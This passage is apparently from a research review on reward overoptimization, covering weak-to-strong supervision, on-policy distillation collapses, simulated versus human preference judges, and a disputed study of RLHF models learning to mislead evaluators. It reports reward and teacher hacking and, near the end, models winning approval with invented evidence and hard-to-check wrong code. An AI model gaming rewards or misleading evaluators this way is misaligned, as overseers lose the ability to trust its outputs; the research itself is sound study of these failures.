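Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

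| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The labels for the last task are human preferences, so it has no answer key in the strict sense. It is also the task closest to training a reward model, and it has the worst results.

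Students usually did better than their supervisors but also learned some of the supervisors' errors. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping each run when accuracy on the true labels peaked would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Stopping when accuracy on the supervisor's labels peaked captured only about a third of that benefit.

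Agreement rates also suggest that students copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time. They can agree on correct answers at most 70% of the time, so the student repeats a mistake at least 10% of the time. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy on all three tasks. Surprisingly, larger students repeated fewer of the mistakes.

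This decline did not depend on repeated text, unlike the one in the T5 experiment. New examples keep a student from memorizing particular labels, but the supervisor makes the same kinds of mistake on them, and the student can learn those. These students were also more capable than their supervisors, so imitating them could hurt performance more.

The most successful remedy was an extra loss term that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it slightly hurt results with small students. In later tests by EleutherAI, a research group, a version of this loss was the only method that showed possible signs of consistent improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong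 Generalization* (2025) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that a strong model should not train too long on weak labels.

### Loops on which teacher and student agree

In 2026, several groups scored students trained by on-policy distillation against answer keys and found that training can fail in a way other than teacher hacking. On-policy distillation always trains on new text, and Tiapkin and colleagues saw no teacher hacking with online data, so the method should be fairly safe from that problem. *Mismatch Matters* lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the open models that used it.

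The usual version of the method needs one number for each token the student writes:

a = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Training makes the token more likely if a is positive and less likely if a is negative. The average of a over the student's choices equals minus the reverse KL divergence. The teacher's and student's probabilities both depend on the text so far, which the student wrote. If that text repeats one sentence many times, almost any language model will give a high probability to another repetition.

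*Mismatch Matters* used about 17,000 math problems to distill Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model not trained to follow instructions. The share of responses containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%, and one student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

To measure how loops affect the teacher, the researchers took loops from real responses and varied the number of repetitions before a fixed continuation. Sixteen repetitions lowered the KL divergence between student and teacher 63-fold and made the teacher's predictions more certain. In a second test, they cut off looping responses 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher generate the next 256 tokens. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. The paper calls this *student-induced teacher hacking* because the student creates the context in which the teacher's predictions match its own.

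Average accuracy on nine sets of problems was 6.9% both before and after training, while the average response grew from about 13,500 tokens to 22,400. Nearly two-thirds of the responses contained no final answer in the required format. Under an answer key, a response without an answer is wrong however predictable its text is. A language model serving as the oracle might have missed the problem, since it too would probably assign each repetition a higher probability than the last.

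These measurements better explain why a loop persists than why it begins. Each token's update uses only that token's log ratio, so a token that leads into a loop gets no direct credit for the agreement that follows. *Mismatch Matters* presents the link between the objective and the loops as a conjecture.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* that averaging over tokens plays a part. Suppose a wrong solution has 500 tokens with an average log ratio of −0.2. If the student adds 7,500 tokens of filler with a log ratio of zero, the response's average shrinks to −0.0125, and the mistakes in the solution count a sixteenth as much. In one of their runs, responses lengthened and accuracy collapsed while the average log ratio kept rising. This is the closest of the 2026 results to teacher hacking as Tiapkin and colleagues define it, since the proxy score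 improved while the gold score fell. In another run, the student instead learned to write a safe opening that the teacher rated highly and then stop.

### Correcting the disagreements

The remedy in *Mismatch Matters*, called TIDE, ignores tokens on which the models roughly agree and treats two kinds of disagreement separately.

The first kind is a token that the student writes but the teacher considers very unlikely. Its log ratio can be hugely negative, and the most negative 1% of tokens supplied nearly half of the total gradient. TIDE replaces a with

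h(a) = 2(e^(a/2) − 1)

which is close to a for small disagreements but never falls below −2. A log ratio of −1 becomes −0.79, and one of −10 becomes −1.99.

The second kind is a token that the teacher favors but the student almost never generates. Where the teacher's top token was outside the student's top 16, the student gave it a median probability of about 0.0002, so four responses per problem would almost never include it. TIDE trains the student directly on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at the positions where the student covers them worst, so the student doesn't have to generate such a token first.

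| Training signal | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens (standard method) | 6.9% | 22,400 |
| The 60% of tokens with the least disagreement | 7.2% | 12,700 |
| The 20% of tokens the student most overrates | 14.6% | 29,700 |
| The same 20%, with h(a) in place of a | 18.6% | 23,600 |
| Only the teacher's missing tokens | 18.3% | 13,900 |
| Both corrections (TIDE) | 20.3% | 7,300 |

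In the third row, concentrating on overrated tokens doubled accuracy but made the responses even longer, so accuracy and length can change independently. When the teacher and student began much closer together, the standard method already worked, and TIDE raised accuracy only from 45.7% to 46.7%.

### Which pairs improve and which collapse

Cui and colleagues compared a successful teacher-student pair with one that collapses. In the successful pair, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers had trained from the student model using reinforcement learning. In the pair that collapses, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table gives results on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

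| Model | Accuracy | Reached length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose even in the collapsed run, so judged by the answer key alone, the run would have looked like a modest success. The researchers could see the collapse only because they also measured length and repetition.

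A second successful teacher, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, also came from the student's starting model. With the JustRL teacher, the success rate rose on 90.6% of the problems that the student could already solve. Cui and colleagues found no problem that only a trained student could solve, but their search favored this conclusion because they gave extra attempts, up to 1,024 per problem, only to the untrained student.

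To measure each teacher's preferences, the researchers sampled responses from the student before training it and averaged the log ratio over the tokens of each response. They ranked the responses by this average and divided them into ten equal groups. Under the JustRL teacher, the groups with higher averages contained more correct answers and shorter responses. Under Qwen3-4B, they contained longer and more repetitive responses, and the pattern was similar under Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

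Qwen3-4B, the teacher, rarely writes looping text itself, so the quality of a teacher's own answers is a poor guide to how it will score a student's. But the untrained student was right only 0.2% of the time, so the ranking contained hardly any correct responses. The ranking shows that the teacher scored looping responses above other bad ones, which is enough to cause problems, but it doesn't show how the teacher would have scored correct responses.

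The student learned these preferences closely. The researchers tracked how far training shifted the student's probabilities toward the tenth of responses the teacher rated highest and away from the tenth it rated lowest. The difference in log-likelihood reached only 0.07 with the JustRL teacher but about 26 with Qwen3-4B. The loss fell smoothly in both runs, with no sign of a problem.

Two interventions tested this explanation while keeping the teacher fixed. In the first, Cui and colleagues excluded from the loss any responses that reached the length limit. The student began to degenerate but then recovered, and its average accuracy on AIME and an easier competition rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. With the 8B teacher, the gain was only 0.5 points. In the second, they started with a student that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. This student never collapsed, and its accuracy reached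 16.4%. Some of that accuracy may come from the better starting model, but the absence of loops supports the idea that training can amplify only what the student already writes.

The results agree with *Mismatch Matters*, but they are not fully independent evidence about which pairs fail, because both papers use the JustRL pair as the successful case and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student that collapses.

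### Teachers that favor wrong answers

Loops are easy to spot and remove, but a teacher that favors fluent, wrong solutions is harder to detect without an answer key. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had student models write 16 responses to each prompt and counted how often a wrong response had a lower reverse KL score than a correct one. The score is log(student's probability / teacher's probability), summed over the response's tokens, and distillation favors the response with the lower score.

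| Teachers | Two sets of math problems | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 12B and 27B | 22–27% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 35–39% | 47–50% | 60–66% |

On the math problems, the signal usually favored the correct response, and going from an 8B to a 32B teacher lowered the error rate by one or two points. Only the Qwen3 teachers on SuperGPQA did clearly worse than chance, and the largest of them did worst.

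The paper describes these as cases where the teacher gives the wrong response a higher likelihood, but the score measures the teacher's likelihood relative to the student's. Suppose the teacher's log-probabilities are −120 for a correct response and −160 for a wrong one, and the student's are −100 and −150. The teacher finds the correct response far more likely, but the scores are 20 and 10, so the wrong one wins with the lower score. The student also gives the wrong response a low probability, which makes the teacher look favorable to it by comparison. The count is still informative about the direction of training because training uses the same ratio.

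Wang and colleagues found that the teacher that solves problems best can produce the worst student. They distilled four teachers into Qwen3-1.7B-Base: the ordinary Qwen3 models with 1.7B and 4B parameters, and a version of each trained further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with rewards for correct answers. The 4B model with GRPO was the strongest problem solver but produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems. The 1.7B model with GRPO produced the best student.

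They explain the results with a measure they call informativeness, the average log ratio per token on correct responses minus the average on wrong ones. It stayed negative for the 4B GRPO teacher, so the signal favored wrong responses throughout. For the 1.7B GRPO teacher, it started negative and later turned positive, and the student's accuracy rose late in training. It stayed near zero for the ordinary models, whose students improved quickly and then stalled. Four runs are too few to show that informativeness predicts success in general. Because the measure uses the student's current responses, a rise may also partly result from the student's improvement.

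Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, examined single tokens without training anything. At a given point in a response, let sⱼ be the student's probability for token j and vⱼ the chance that the student reaches the right answer after writing it. The student's overall chance is v̄ = Σ sⱼvⱼ. Differentiating it with respect to the score (logit) that determines sⱼ gives the ideal push on each token, which can be compared with the push from distillation:

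ideal push = sⱼ(vⱼ − v̄)

distillation push = sⱼ(aⱼ − ā), where ā = Σ sⱼaⱼ

An invented example has three possible tokens.

| Student | Teacher | Chance of right answer | Ideal push | Distillation push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.040 | −0.197 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.096 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.056 | 0.162 |

The teacher rightly discourages the first token but strongly encourages the worst one. The cosine similarity between the two pushes is only 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions.

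Real values were about as low. Armandpour and colleagues estimated the chances by sampling at least 45,000 continuations per question for Qwen3 students with 0.6B and 1.7B parameters. The average similarity was 0.001 to 0.012 in responses that ended correctly and 0.028 to 0.058 in those that ended wrongly, a statistically clear difference in three of the four combinations of student and dataset. Teachers therefore help most where the student is failing, although small positive values can still add up over a long response.

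This study gives only indirect support to the idea that a stronger teacher may be less useful. Five of its eight "teachers" were the student itself with a worked solution in its prompt. For the 1.7B student, larger models were better teachers than this arrangement on the reading dataset BoolQ but not on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and no single choice of teacher was best everywhere.

### Why new text was enough for T5

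Several differences could explain why some of the math students did worse than the T5 students, although both trained on new text.

| Difference | T5 experiment | Math experiments | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summaries, translations, instructions | Competition problems | None in these papers |
| Text length | Mostly short | Thousands of tokens | Indirect: excluding responses at the length limit reversed a collapse |
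| Student's starting point | Already trained on the oracle's answers | Base model in the main collapsed runs | Direct: supervised fine-tuning prevented the collapse |
| Choice of teacher | Trained on the same answers as the student | Varied | Partial: changing only the teacher changed the outcome |
| Loss | Compares full distributions | Uses the log ratio of the token written | Partial: TIDE improved accuracy and shortened responses |
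| Measure of truth | Distance from the oracle | Correct final answers | None in these papers |

The student's starting point is the best-supported explanation. The first stage of the T5 experiment resembles the supervised fine-tuning that prevented collapse in Cui and colleagues' experiment, so a T5 student may have produced too few bad responses for distillation to amplify.

The loss probably matters too. When TIDE trained only on the teacher's missing tokens, it used more of the teacher's distribution than the standard method, and the average response was more than a third shorter. But nobody in these experiments repeated a collapsed run with the full-distribution loss from T5, or ran T5 with the log ratio of single tokens. The effect of text length is also hard to separate from the effect of the task, since the long responses were all solutions to math problems.

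The main T5 metric could also hide a failure, because it averages over the oracle's text and is barely affected by what the student writes on its own. Suppose a student matches the oracle exactly in 52% of its responses and falls into loops that the oracle would never write in the other 48%. It gives each of the oracle's responses 52% of the probability that the oracle gives it, so its divergence from the oracle is log(1/0.52), or 0.65 nats for an entire response. A student could therefore lower this metric throughout training and still loop in nearly half of its answers. Counting repetition in the T5 students' own summaries would show whether any of them loop.

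## Simulated judges compared with people

Researchers use oracles because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. The results of oracle experiments carry over to real training only if human judges would have produced similar ones. Most of the experiments described so far did not include people, so they cannot show whether this is true. Several studies between 2017 and 2024 tested it by comparing people with a computed standard, though their models are far weaker than today's and their percentages are out of date.

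### Game scores and human labels

Simulated judges are easiest to compare with people when a task already has a score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games without showing them the score. The agents learned from comparisons between pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. In some runs, people chose the better clip. In others, the judge was an oracle, a program that chose the clip with the higher true score.

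The robotics experiments compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as effective as a synthetic label and equally effective, except on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where human labels worked much better. For that task, people were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true score also included a bonus for standing upright, but that bonus was cruder and helped the agent less.

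The Atari agents learned from 5,500 human labels. On most games these worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer, or 3,300. Two games stood out:

- In Qbert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level. Short clips of this game can be confusing, so people may have struggled to judge them.
- In Enduro, a racing game, human labels beat even training on the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely scores. People gave it credit for getting closer to the cars ahead.

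Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels were otherwise less useful than an oracle's because people made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at an uneven pace. An uneven pace is a problem even when the labels are correct, because labels that arrive all at once cover only a narrow part of the game. An oracle avoids this by answering each query immediately.

The evidence is thin because each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of three or five runs. The researchers also made the oracle easier for people to match by removing the original robotics scores' penalty for large torques, which nobody can see in a video. In distillation, *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports comparable results from human and oracle teachers in one experiment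 with image classifiers.

The experiments with synthetic labels also produced an early case of overoptimization. When all the labels came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true score. Collecting labels throughout training worked better, which is consistent with the later results on repeated rounds of RLHF.

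### From scores to preferences

An oracle with a score still needs a rule for turning scores into choices. Christiano and colleagues' program always picked the higher total, but people make occasional errors even when the difference is large. When fitting the reward model, the researchers therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 0.9·σ(r₁ − r₂) + 0.05

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The probability stays between 5% and 95%, which limits the loss from a wrong label. If the reward model scores one clip ten points higher but the other is labeled as preferred, the loss is 10 nats under the plain Bradley–Terry model but at most 3 nats (−log 0.05) under this one.

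Both versions assume that people add up the rewards within a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They measure this with *regret*, the amount of reward that a clip's decisions gave up. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end))

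where V is the highest total reward an agent could still collect from a given point. The paper illustrates the difference with an agent walking to a goal and a car near a wall. Here are both cases with invented numbers, where the walker loses a point for every step.

| Clip | Summed reward | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker takes two steps toward the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
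| Walker takes two steps away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |
| Car escapes a crash with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car speeds toward a wall | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

An oracle that uses summed reward is indifferent between the walker's two clips. With Bradley–Terry probabilities, it has a 73% chance of preferring the car heading for the wall, because the crash has not happened yet. An oracle that uses regret has a 98% chance of preferring the walker who approaches the goal, and it almost always prefers the car that escapes.

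Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple grid-based game and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward. Reward functions learned by assuming that people judge by regret also led to policies that better matched what people wanted. But people's choices can depend on their instructions. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip, which encourages judging by summed reward. The labelers for the racing game Enduro gave credit for progress anyway, which is closer to regret.

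The rule also affects what a reward model can learn from unlimited data. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or gamble on an even chance of W or nothing. If an oracle compares the outcomes by summed reward and never errs, its labels show only that W is better than 1 and 1 is better than nothing. The gamble is worth taking on average only if W is above 2, but W = 1.5 and W = 3 produce identical labels. Random errors would reveal the size of the difference in reward, because they become rarer as it grows. Knox and colleagues prove that noise-free preferences based on regret do not have this problem. Gao and colleagues' noise-free labels also showed only which of two answers was better, not by how much.

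For language models, the choice between summed reward and regret often makes no difference. Knox and colleagues show that the two rules agree when both clips start from the same point, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events after an action. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the task ends with the answer. The rules can disagree in a longer conversation, where a clarifying question might earn little immediate reward but make a better answer possible later.

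### Deliberately imperfect judges

Another way to make an oracle more realistic is to give it human weaknesses. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated teachers that choose between clips with probability

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where G = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

Here r_t is the true reward at step t of a clip with H steps. The constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip, and a γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip.

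| Teacher | Setting | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1 | Always picks the higher total |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | 10% of answers flipped | Errs as often on clear pairs as on close ones |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Largely forgets the start of a clip |
| Equal | Threshold for ties | Calls close pairs equal |
| Skip | Minimum reward | Rejects pairs in which neither clip is good |

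The stochastic teacher picks the worse clip 48% of the time when the totals differ by 0.1, but less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. For the myopic teacher, an event 22 steps before the end counts about a tenth as much as one at the end.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robotic manipulation tasks. Both did fairly well with the oracle, equal and skip teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, which give wrong labels. Experiments with perfect labels can therefore make an algorithm look better than it would with human labels. On the harder walking task, however, two of the human-like teachers, equal and skip, were more useful than the oracle, which has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good.

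Lee and colleagues did not fit these weaknesses to human data, and they acknowledge that any one of them alone may not model people accurately. They tested one at a time, although real annotators have several at once. Only the myopic teacher errs in a consistent direction, because it underweights the start of every clip. None of the teachers favors a feature that the true reward ignores, as annotators do when they prefer long answers. Collecting more labels would not average out that kind of bias.

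### Human ratings under strong optimization

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that quality fell under strong optimization when people judged it, two years before Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a gold reward model. Most of the experiments covered so far measure quality with a model's score, so the fall they show could in principle be a quirk of using one model to judge another.

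Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used PPO to optimize a series of policies against an early version of this model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization got stronger, people's ratings fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

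Independent noise cannot make the correlation negative, so the reward model must have overrated particular kinds of summary.

One such error was a bias toward longer summaries. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries. When an edit made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A policy can exploit this bias by writing more, and the final policies did write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred these summaries to the originals by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

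The researchers also tested ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. In best-of-n selection, human ratings peaked sooner and much lower with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised baseline models. For summaries from models trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. A developer who tested ROUGE only on the supervised models would have overestimated its accuracy on the models trained on feedback.

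These results support the general shape of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, in which quality rises and then falls. They do not test the fitted formulas or show that gold reward model scores peak at the same point as human ratings. That would require human and gold scores for the same series of policies.

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment and hired labelers to apply it, so the labelers were also proxies, in this case for the researchers. In an earlier project, labelers had given high ratings to summaries the researchers considered poor. This time, the researchers trained the labelers and monitored their work. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so there was little room for improvement by that measure.

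### Simulated annotators and crowdworkers

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, made the most direct comparison between training on simulated preferences and training on human ones. They built 13 simulated annotators from several language models and prompts. For training, they flipped 25% of the labels at random, the same rate that Coste and colleagues later used in noisy ensemble tests. The human labels came from 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of test questions.

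Without the flips, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. But judges with similar agreement rates can still make different mistakes, as the equally accurate Qwen and Llama proxies did.

The researchers therefore ran the whole training process twice, once with simulated labels and evaluation and once with human ones. All the policies started from a LLaMA 7B model fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

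| Method | Simulated training and evaluation | Human training and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (training on best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples (starting policy) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Training on the preferred answers only | 36.6% | 37.9% |

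The two rankings differ only in the order of the two fine-tuned models, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. The paper's headline figure of 0.98 also includes models the researchers did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B. Their quality varies so widely that almost any competent judge would rank them correctly, so 0.94 is more informative, although it is based on only six methods.

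The simulation was much less reliable as a guide to whether a particular policy had improved. People preferred the best simulation-trained PPO policy's answers to Davinci003's 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the starting policy. In simulation, PPO had raised the win rate by ten points. The human win rates have standard errors of nearly two points, so a small gain is possible, but a ten-point gain is very unlikely. The oracle correctly ranked PPO as the best method, but most of the improvement it measured did not appear in people's preferences.

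### Noise and overoptimization in the simulator

Dubois and colleagues also tracked win rates as optimization became stronger. The win rate rose and then fell with both human labels and the noisy simulated annotators. It did not fall when they used a single GPT-4 prompt as both annotator and judge. A researcher using that oracle would have concluded that developers could optimize for much longer than they really can. That oracle also rated best-of-1,024 well above PPO, whereas people rated PPO higher.

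The researchers suspected that inconsistent labels were part of the cause. To measure inconsistency, they calculated how often a new label from a judge differed from the majority of three other labels from the same judge or pool. These rates translate into error rates for single labels under a simple assumption, that every pair has a right answer and each label is independently wrong with probability e. The majority of three is then wrong with probability

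m = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

and the new label differs from the majority with probability e(1 − m) + (1 − e)m. Solving for e gives the third column.

| Judge | Measured difference from majority | Implied error rate | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 8% | No |
| 13 simulated annotators | 0.26 | 20% | Used only for evaluation |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 27% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | 35% | Yes |

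The implied rates are consistent, since flipping a quarter of labels that are already wrong 20% of the time gives an error rate of 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 35%. In practice, people err more on close pairs, and some pairs have no right answer, but the figures suggest that the simulator was somewhat noisier than the crowdworkers it imitated, while GPT-4 was far more consistent.

Random errors weaken the signal that the reward model learns from. If a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average label is 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. This average is 0.84 for the GPT-4 prompt, 0.46 for the crowdworkers and 0.30 for the noisy simulation. With the same number of pairs, noisier labels should produce a less accurate proxy, whose errors should matter earlier in optimization. Overoptimization was strongest with both label noise and the 13 annotators, but it also seemed to appear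 with label noise alone.

Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization with noise-free labels, so noise isn't necessary for it in general. Their proxies were smaller than the oracle, and they optimized further than Dubois and colleagues, who used best-of-n only up to about n = 1,024, or 5.9 nats. The GPT-4 curve might therefore also have turned down with more optimization.

The noisy simulation was more realistic but worse for training models that people would use. A PPO policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, a more consistent judge, reached a human win rate of 50%, compared with 43% for the noisy simulation and 55% for human labels. The noisy simulation was the better oracle for studying overoptimization because its labels were unreliable in a similar way to human ones.

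Simulated and human annotators can share a bias, so neither guarantees quality. Both preferred longer answers, and training with either made answers longer. The starting policy's answers averaged 278 characters, while best-of-16 answers averaged 570. Even if the extra length had no value, an oracle that matched human preferences perfectly would score the longer answers higher.

### Approval without correctness

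Gao and colleagues named the gap between labels and human intent as the main omission from their design. Measuring that gap requires human approval and an independent record of the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used both, on two tasks with known answers:

- QuALITY asks questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The answer key comes from three to five people who worked without a time limit.
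- APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

The researchers optimized 7B models with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

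The programming proxy imitated the human evaluators well. Its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, while two evaluators correlated with each other at 0.63. The full set of tests, which defines the ground truth, correlated with the evaluators at only 0.49. A developer choosing a judge by its agreement with people would therefore have chosen the proxy over the full set of tests.

The final evaluators were 35 freelancers for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the code. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an output came from before or after training. In all three experiments, approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed.

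| Experiment | Change in approval (points) | Evaluator error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

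After the model was trained with the first reward model, its arguments led evaluators to choose the wrong answer 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

The approval and error figures also show where the extra approval came from. Let W be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, R the share that are right and approved, and C the share that are right. Approval is W + R, and the evaluators' error rate is W + (C − R). If C stays the same,

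change in W = (change in approval + change in error rate)/2

change in R = (change in approval − change in error rate)/2

For programming, W rises by about 14.4 points and R barely changes, so almost all the new approval went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, W rises by 8.4 points and R by 1.0. With the reward model for arguments, W rises by 10.8 points and R falls by 4.8, so people also approved fewer of the correct answers. These figures are approximate because correctness changed slightly.

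With an oracle trained to predict these evaluators' approval, both the proxy and the gold score would have risen in every case. There would have been no sign of overoptimization, even though the models had hardly improved according to the answer key.

Wen and colleagues found no sign that the evaluators had become careless. The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment. The outputs had changed in ways that made errors harder to find. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. Incorrect programs used fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, yet often passed every test an evaluator wrote.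 In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests but looked correct to the evaluator, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage carefully in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The results apply to people who cannot fully check an answer, which is common when people rate chatbots but differs from expert review.

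As a control, the researchers also trained models using correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The researchers took this as evidence that their training code worked and that the flawed rewards had caused the problem.

That interpretation is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They think these bugs may explain much of the evidence. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims.

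Chandna and colleagues question whether Wen and colleagues showed ordinary training rewarding a model for misleading people. They do not dispute the general idea that optimizing for human feedback can do this. If the bugs affected only the training, the human evaluations still show that a policy can gain approval without becoming more accurate. But neither those evaluations nor a single corrected experiment can establish how often normal RLHF produces such a policy.
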